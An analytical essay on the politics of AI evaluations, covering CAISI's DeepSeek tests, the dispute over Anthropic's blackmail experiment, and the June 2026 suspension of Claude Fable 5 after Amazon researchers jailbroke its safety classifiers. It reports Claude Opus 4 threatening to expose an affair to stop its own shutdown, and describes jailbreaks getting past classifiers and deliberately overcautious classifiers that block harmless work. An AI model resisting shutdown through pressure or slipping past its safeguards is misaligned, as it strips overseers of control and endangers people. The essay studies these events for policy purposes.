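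The evaluation also went out of date quickly. The same week, DeepSeek released a newer model that CAISI had not tested. By the following May, CAISI (2026) had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most competitive American alternative on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone still citing the 2025 cost result would have misled their audience.

A narrower policy fits the evidence better. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). If an agent is 12 times as likely to obey an attacker, that is a good reason to keep it away from government email, whichever country it comes from.

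The Trump administration also chose the subject, directing CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Elected leaders are entitled to set an agency's priorities, but evaluators assigned to report on the faults of Chinese models will find some, however fairly they work.

Developers also choose what to test, usually in their own favour. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's set it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions (90% against 91%) but did much worse on a private programming test (44% against 60%). DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the private questions. Both sets of scores may be accurate, and the difference shows how much a developer can gain by choosing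 which ones to publish.

### Blackmail and the dispute over scheming tests

Evaluators can be tempted to exaggerate danger, because alarming results attract attention and sometimes money. In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to an invented user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the result led to headlines about an AI system that resorts to blackmail, and to a mention in Congress. Most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail.

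Aengus Lynch, the lead author of Anthropic's study of blackmail by AI models, said the researchers kept closing off harmless options until the harmful one looked best. If the model decided to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line stating that he was on a plane. Lynch stressed that they never told the model to blackmail anyone, and that it could always have accepted its replacement.

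The researchers searched for conditions that would make a model choose blackmail, so their method can show that a model is capable of it, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why.

In July 2025, researchers at UK AISI wrote that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated interpretations. A control condition would help rule out ordinary explanations, such as that the model was following instructions. The researchers compared the field to research in the 1970s on teaching chimpanzees sign language, when excited scientists read too much into a few striking episodes.

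David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that this criticism showed evaluations to have "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". He had a point about the blackmail experiment, since Lynch said the researchers had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. But UK AISI had not condemned evaluations as a whole, and it wanted better experiments because it took the risk seriously. It said that its criticisms did not apply to every paper and that the field already had many examples of good practice. For example, it credited a study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with a strong control condition.

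Sacks dropped the qualifications from UK AISI's paper and generalized its narrow conclusion, much as the headline writers had done with Anthropic's experiment. His version suited his politics, and he later warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, according to Hindustan Times.

Researchers disagree about how much they are to blame when others misinterpret their results. Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's experiment, said that his team had always prominently disclosed its artificial setting, and that researchers are not necessarily at fault for others' misinterpretations. This is reasonable, but a team that sets out to make a shocking demonstration can foresee shocking headlines. Harry Mayne of Oxford University considers frightening demonstrations a legitimate way to win over policymakers, provided that people keep them separate from scientific measurement. That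 separation is difficult to maintain because people who read the headlines rarely know which of the two is being reported.

### Protections for evaluators

Evaluators can make a result harder to distort by deciding as much as possible before they see it. CAISI committed in advance to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which helps answer any charge that it chose the tests that made the model look worst. The commitment doesn't show that the benchmarks were fair. UK AISI researchers studying scheming now define their hypotheses before they design experiments. OpenAI similarly registered predictions about GPT-5.4 Thinking before releasing it.

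These commitments leave the wording of the conclusion open, and most of the pressure falls on that wording. An evaluator could settle it in advance too. For version 3.2, the evaluator might commit in the plan to describing the scores of non-experts using the model as "below the apprentices' level on these exercises" if they solve fewer than 16 discovery tasks and fewer than 14 exploitation tasks. If they reach either number, the evaluator would report that the inability argument has failed. An official who wanted softer wording would then have to ask for a visible change to the plan.

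Some public bodies have a legal right to publish. Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, partly because of BSE, and the law allows it to publish the advice it gives ministers. Illinois will require developers to publish their annual audits within 30 days. A bipartisan bill would establish CAISI in law and raise its budget to $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously, according to FedScoop. Transformer expects the bill to help protect CAISI from political influence. But a law that only guaranteed CAISI's existence would still let an official stop its reports, so Congress would also need to require it to publish them, with a narrow exception for details that would help attackers.

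A fixed timetable strengthens this right. Statistical agencies in Britain and America announce the dates of important releases well in advance, so everybody notices a delay. But a timetable does not protect the people who produce the figures. The weak jobs figures came out on schedule, and McEntarfer was dismissed the same day. A law could protect evaluators by giving their director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct.

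Requiring evaluators to state what they did not test has been tried less. CAISI did so voluntarily in its GLM-5.2 report, explaining that it had not tested Z.ai's own online service, and that people can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, so its results measure only how easy the model is to misuse through prompting. From 2029, California will require auditors to list what they did not assess, but only the company has to see the list. Neither measure binds the people who quote the report. American companies that advertise the benefits of a medicine must also state its major risks, and a similar rule could require a developer that advertises a test result to name the main dangers that the test did not cover.

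Evaluators also need to be able to correct people who misuse their work, as the UK Statistics Authority does for official figures. In September 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, wrote publicly to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, to complain about "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson had repeated the claim that Britain would regain control of about £350 million a week by leaving the European Union. He rejected the criticism, and many people went on believing the figure, but journalists could report that the Authority disputed it.

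Norgrove could write that letter because his organisation answers to Parliament, not to a minister. CAISI is part of the department that Lutnick runs, so an evaluator there would have to contradict their own boss to point out that tests of DeepSeek do not show that all foreign AI is dangerous.

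## The suspension and approval of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, from all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The public case for each decision relied heavily on one method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and both times people overstated what the evidence showed.

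### From release to return

In April, Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 9 June, the company released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Those safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic made them deliberately overcautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests.

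| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers have found a way past a Fable 5 safeguard |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without its approval. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality, so it withdraws both models from everyone |
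| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the organisations approved to use Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure. The case for approving it therefore depended on who would use it. Fable 5 was meant for the public, so the case for approving it depended on whether its classifiers could stop misuse.

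### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon does not appear to have published its researchers' report. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris said the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves.

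This shows that someone using the jailbreak could get at least that much help, which is not much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it did not state in its post how many attempts each model needed. An easy test also cannot separate a strong model from a weak one, and Anthropic did not report whether anyone tried the same jailbreak on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, which would matter most to an attacker.

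### What the government inferred

According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, officials went much further and concluded from the report that jailbreaks giving users access to Mythos's dangerous capabilities were imminent. That is a forecast about other jailbreaks, or about other uses of this one, and the results that Anthropic and Moussouris describe do not test it.

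A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence of a serious one, because nearly every model has narrow ones. Suppose officials had thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5 had a serious, undiscovered weakness. Suppose also that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak 90% of the time if the model had such a weakness, and 80% of the time if it did not. The Amazon report should then have raised the officials' estimate only to about 22%.

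Better evidence for the government's worry was already public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak by UK AISI. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. By contrast, SC Media reports that participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Officials would have learned more about how soon a serious jailbreak might appear from these two results than from the Amazon report.

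### The dispute over the suspension

The administration's case starts from Anthropic's own judgment that the model was too dangerous for the public without safeguards. Fable 5 was therefore only as safe as those safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people could easily get past them, the risk might be large enough to justify government intervention.

David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the administration's side. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. He disputed that the jailbreak was minor, saying it let people operate a cyberweapon. He described his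 account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and mentioned only a "national security threat". Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic had asked Moussouris for her opinion. But the company later needed about two weeks to fix the problem and satisfy the government, so its only real choice on 12 June was whether to withdraw the model.

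Anthropic's objections were partly about procedure. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not specify the security concern, and the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public and stood to lose a great deal from the order, but this does not make its argument about narrow jailbreaks wrong.

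Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, and told Axios only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy brought up the finding on a call arranged for another purpose, and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act against Anthropic alone. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep the model on sale.

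An official told Axios that the controls covered only Anthropic because no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set, so the administration did not regard the others as national security threats. This is a coherent answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, since the official was worried about the abilities that the safeguards held back, and weaker models have fewer of them. But the argument still needed evidence that the jailbreak, or one like it, could unlock those abilities.

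By the evening of 14 June, more than 40 outside security specialists, led by Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, had signed a letter opposing the controls, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, argues that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking the best tools away from defenders is dangerous. The signatories asked that any regulation be based on scientific evaluations, go through democratic rule-making, give companies time to fix problems, and do no more than public safety requires.

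According to Kahn (2026), Moussouris, who signed the letter, found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The signatories know the work well, but most apparently had not read the report, and many use these models in their jobs. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what defenders would lose but weaker evidence of what the Amazon researchers found.

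#### Reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak

The Amazon report may have been only part of the reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

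If these concerns drove the decision, no test of Fable 5's safeguards could have resolved them, because stronger classifiers on the public version do not affect who receives Mythos. The order should have stated the concerns so that Anthropic could respond and outsiders could judge whether withdrawing Fable 5 was a sensible remedy.

### How people restated the evidence for approval

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The claims about its safeguards then became stronger as other people repeated them.

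| Who made the claim | Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | The percentage, without the number of attempts |
| CyberScoop | It blocks the technique "99.9%" of the time | None |
| Anthropic | CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong" | None from CAISI |
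| Infosecurity Magazine | CAISI's researchers "described" the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's post |
| Resilient Cyber | CAISI "independently verified" the figure of over 99% | None |
| Lutnick | The government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 | No published analysis |

The correct figure is "over 99%", not 99.9%. It appears in Anthropic's post, and Infosecurity Magazine and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* both repeat it. A rate over 99% could let through up to ten attempts in 1,000, while 99.9% would let through only one. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 300 attempts without a failure to support a figure of 99% and about 3,000 to support 99.9%.

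Even the correct figure covers only one technique, which limits what it can show about the whole system. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. A panel of three AI models checked each apparent success. The most effective kind of attack got harmful answers to 6.1% of the requests, compared with 11.5% for Opus 4.8. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure, which counts cases of one known technique, while Franco counted requests on many subjects that an attacker could eventually get answered. A measure like Franco's is more useful for judging how Fable 5 holds up against a persistent attacker, though his categories go well beyond hacking.

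Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. The company describes the behaviour the classifier was built to stop as routine defensive work. If so, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful to defenders and barely improved its safety.

#### CAISI's reported verdict

CAISI tested Fable 5 but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published any report or statement about it. Its verdict is known only from one sentence that Anthropic, the model's developer, wrote while trying to reassure customers and officials. Anthropic attributed the opinion to researchers at CAISI and did not call it a formal finding of the centre. It wrote that the researchers "agree", which leaves unclear whether they chose the words "extraordinarily strong" or accepted Anthropic's description.

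The wording covers both the old and the new safeguards, so CAISI's researchers apparently thought highly even of the old ones, which Amazon had got past and the government had considered inadequate. Their opinion may be right, since a very strong system can still have a narrow weakness. But it cannot explain why the model was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June, and officials cannot tell from the word "strong" how likely a serious jailbreak is.

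None of this is reason to think that Anthropic invented the verdict. It has published less flattering results from the same testers before, reporting that CAISI and UK AISI had found a range of vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after release in an earlier collaboration. But outsiders could not check the new claim. The halt on CAISI's publications was apparently still in force, since the letter from Senator Budd's office asking officials to relax it is dated 26 June, four days before Anthropic's post. If CAISI's researchers thought the company had overstated their view, they could not easily have corrected it.

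The Resilient Cyber newsletter's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) then presented CAISI's general opinion as an independent check of Anthropic's own percentage. A reader could easily make the same mistake, because the opinion follows the percentage in the same paragraph of Anthropic's post.

#### What Lutnick approved

"Approve" had a legal meaning here. The order of 12 June required government permission before any foreign national could use the models, and Lutnick was announcing that Anthropic no longer faced that restriction. The department named no safety requirement for the model, although a reader who saw "analyze and approve" could reasonably assume that officials had tested the model and found that it met one. In the statement CyberScoop quotes, Lutnick described the aims of the work as alignment across the government and American leadership in AI, and did not mention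 the model's safety.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

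| Criterion | What it measures | How the Amazon finding might score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Fairly low, on the evidence in the report |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Uncertain, though Moussouris found the jailbreak easy |
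| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | High, at least once the press had described it |

Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at level 0. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored highly on capability gain. It would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it also means that the same jailbreak scores lower as developers release stronger models, even if attackers can do more harm. If two companies had both released dangerous models, each could cite the other's model to argue that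 a jailbreak of its own added no capability.

Under Anthropic's reading, the Amazon finding would be level 0, and hardly anyone would withdraw a model over that. The scale could have prevented the suspension if the government had accepted it beforehand and had an independent team repeat the comparison with weaker models. But an official who thought the jailbreak would also work on harder flaws would have scored capability gain above zero. The two sides could have used the scale to identify which experiment to run, but they would still have had to run it to learn the result. The scale also could not have settled the government's concerns about who had access to Mythos.

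The scale would have had even less effect on the decision to approve Fable 5, because it rates jailbreaks that have already been found, and an official deciding on a release also has to consider undiscovered ones. A level 0 rating would have meant that the reported jailbreak was no reason to keep Fable 5 off the market, but it would not have shown that the other safeguards were good enough.

Who does the assessing is also a problem. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Fortune (2026) noted that the initial group did not include OpenAI. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility. Resilient Cyber also wants scores to reflect where a model is used, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do less harm than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

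CNAS proposed a rival scale for rating jailbreaks, to be applied through a permanent government process. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and rate how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain the method. They would also rate whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or extended work by an agent, which Anthropic's four criteria do not score separately. In June there was no comparison by anyone other than Anthropic, and this process would have produced one. The agencies would decide whether to authorise public disclosure, however, so the public might still have had to trust their findings without seeing the evidence.

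### What the published evidence supported

On 12 June, officials could have stated that Amazon had reported a narrow jailbreak, that no independent party had compared the results with other models, and that they wanted a short pause for that comparison. Under the cost-of-error rule, a short pause needs less evidence than an open-ended ban.

On 30 June, the published evidence would have supported this statement from the Commerce Department:

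> We have lifted the export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic has not published the number of attempts behind that figure. It also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has published no results. As of today, Anthropic knows of no universal jailbreak. Testers have found narrower ones, and we expect them to find more. Our decision allows Anthropic to offer the model again but does not certify that the model is safe.
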